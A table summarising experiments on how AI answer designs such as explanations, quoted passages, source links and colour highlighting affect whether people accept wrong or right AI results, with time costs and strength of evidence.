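| Design | Effect on wrong results | Effect on right results | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI explanation with the answer | People accept more of them | People accept more of them | Saves time but leaves more errors unnoticed | Strong: similar results in four experiments |
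| Passages or quotations in place of an explanation | People catch more of them | People reject more of them than with an explanation | About 8 to 90 seconds more per item | Fairly strong, but the benefit over no help faded with practice |
| Links to accurate sources | People accept fewer of them | People accept more of them | 11 to 30 seconds per question; most people never click | Moderate: one large experiment with good sources |
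| Arguments for and against | People accept fewer than with a one-sided explanation | Less help than a one-sided explanation | More text to read | Moderate: two experiments, with no gain over showing evidence |
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking | People accept fewer of them | Probably a small loss | More complex to use | Moderate for other tasks, with one reported failure; weak for search |
| Chatbot that coaches instead of answering | No clear effect | Not tested | Three minutes of chat; fewer people open results | Weak: one experiment |
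| Line-by-line checkpoints | People catch more distorted claims | Unknown | More time and mental effort | Weak: 16 people |
| Colour on doubtful figures | People catch more of them | No clear loss | Little extra effort | Limited: the researchers arranged for the colours to match the errors |
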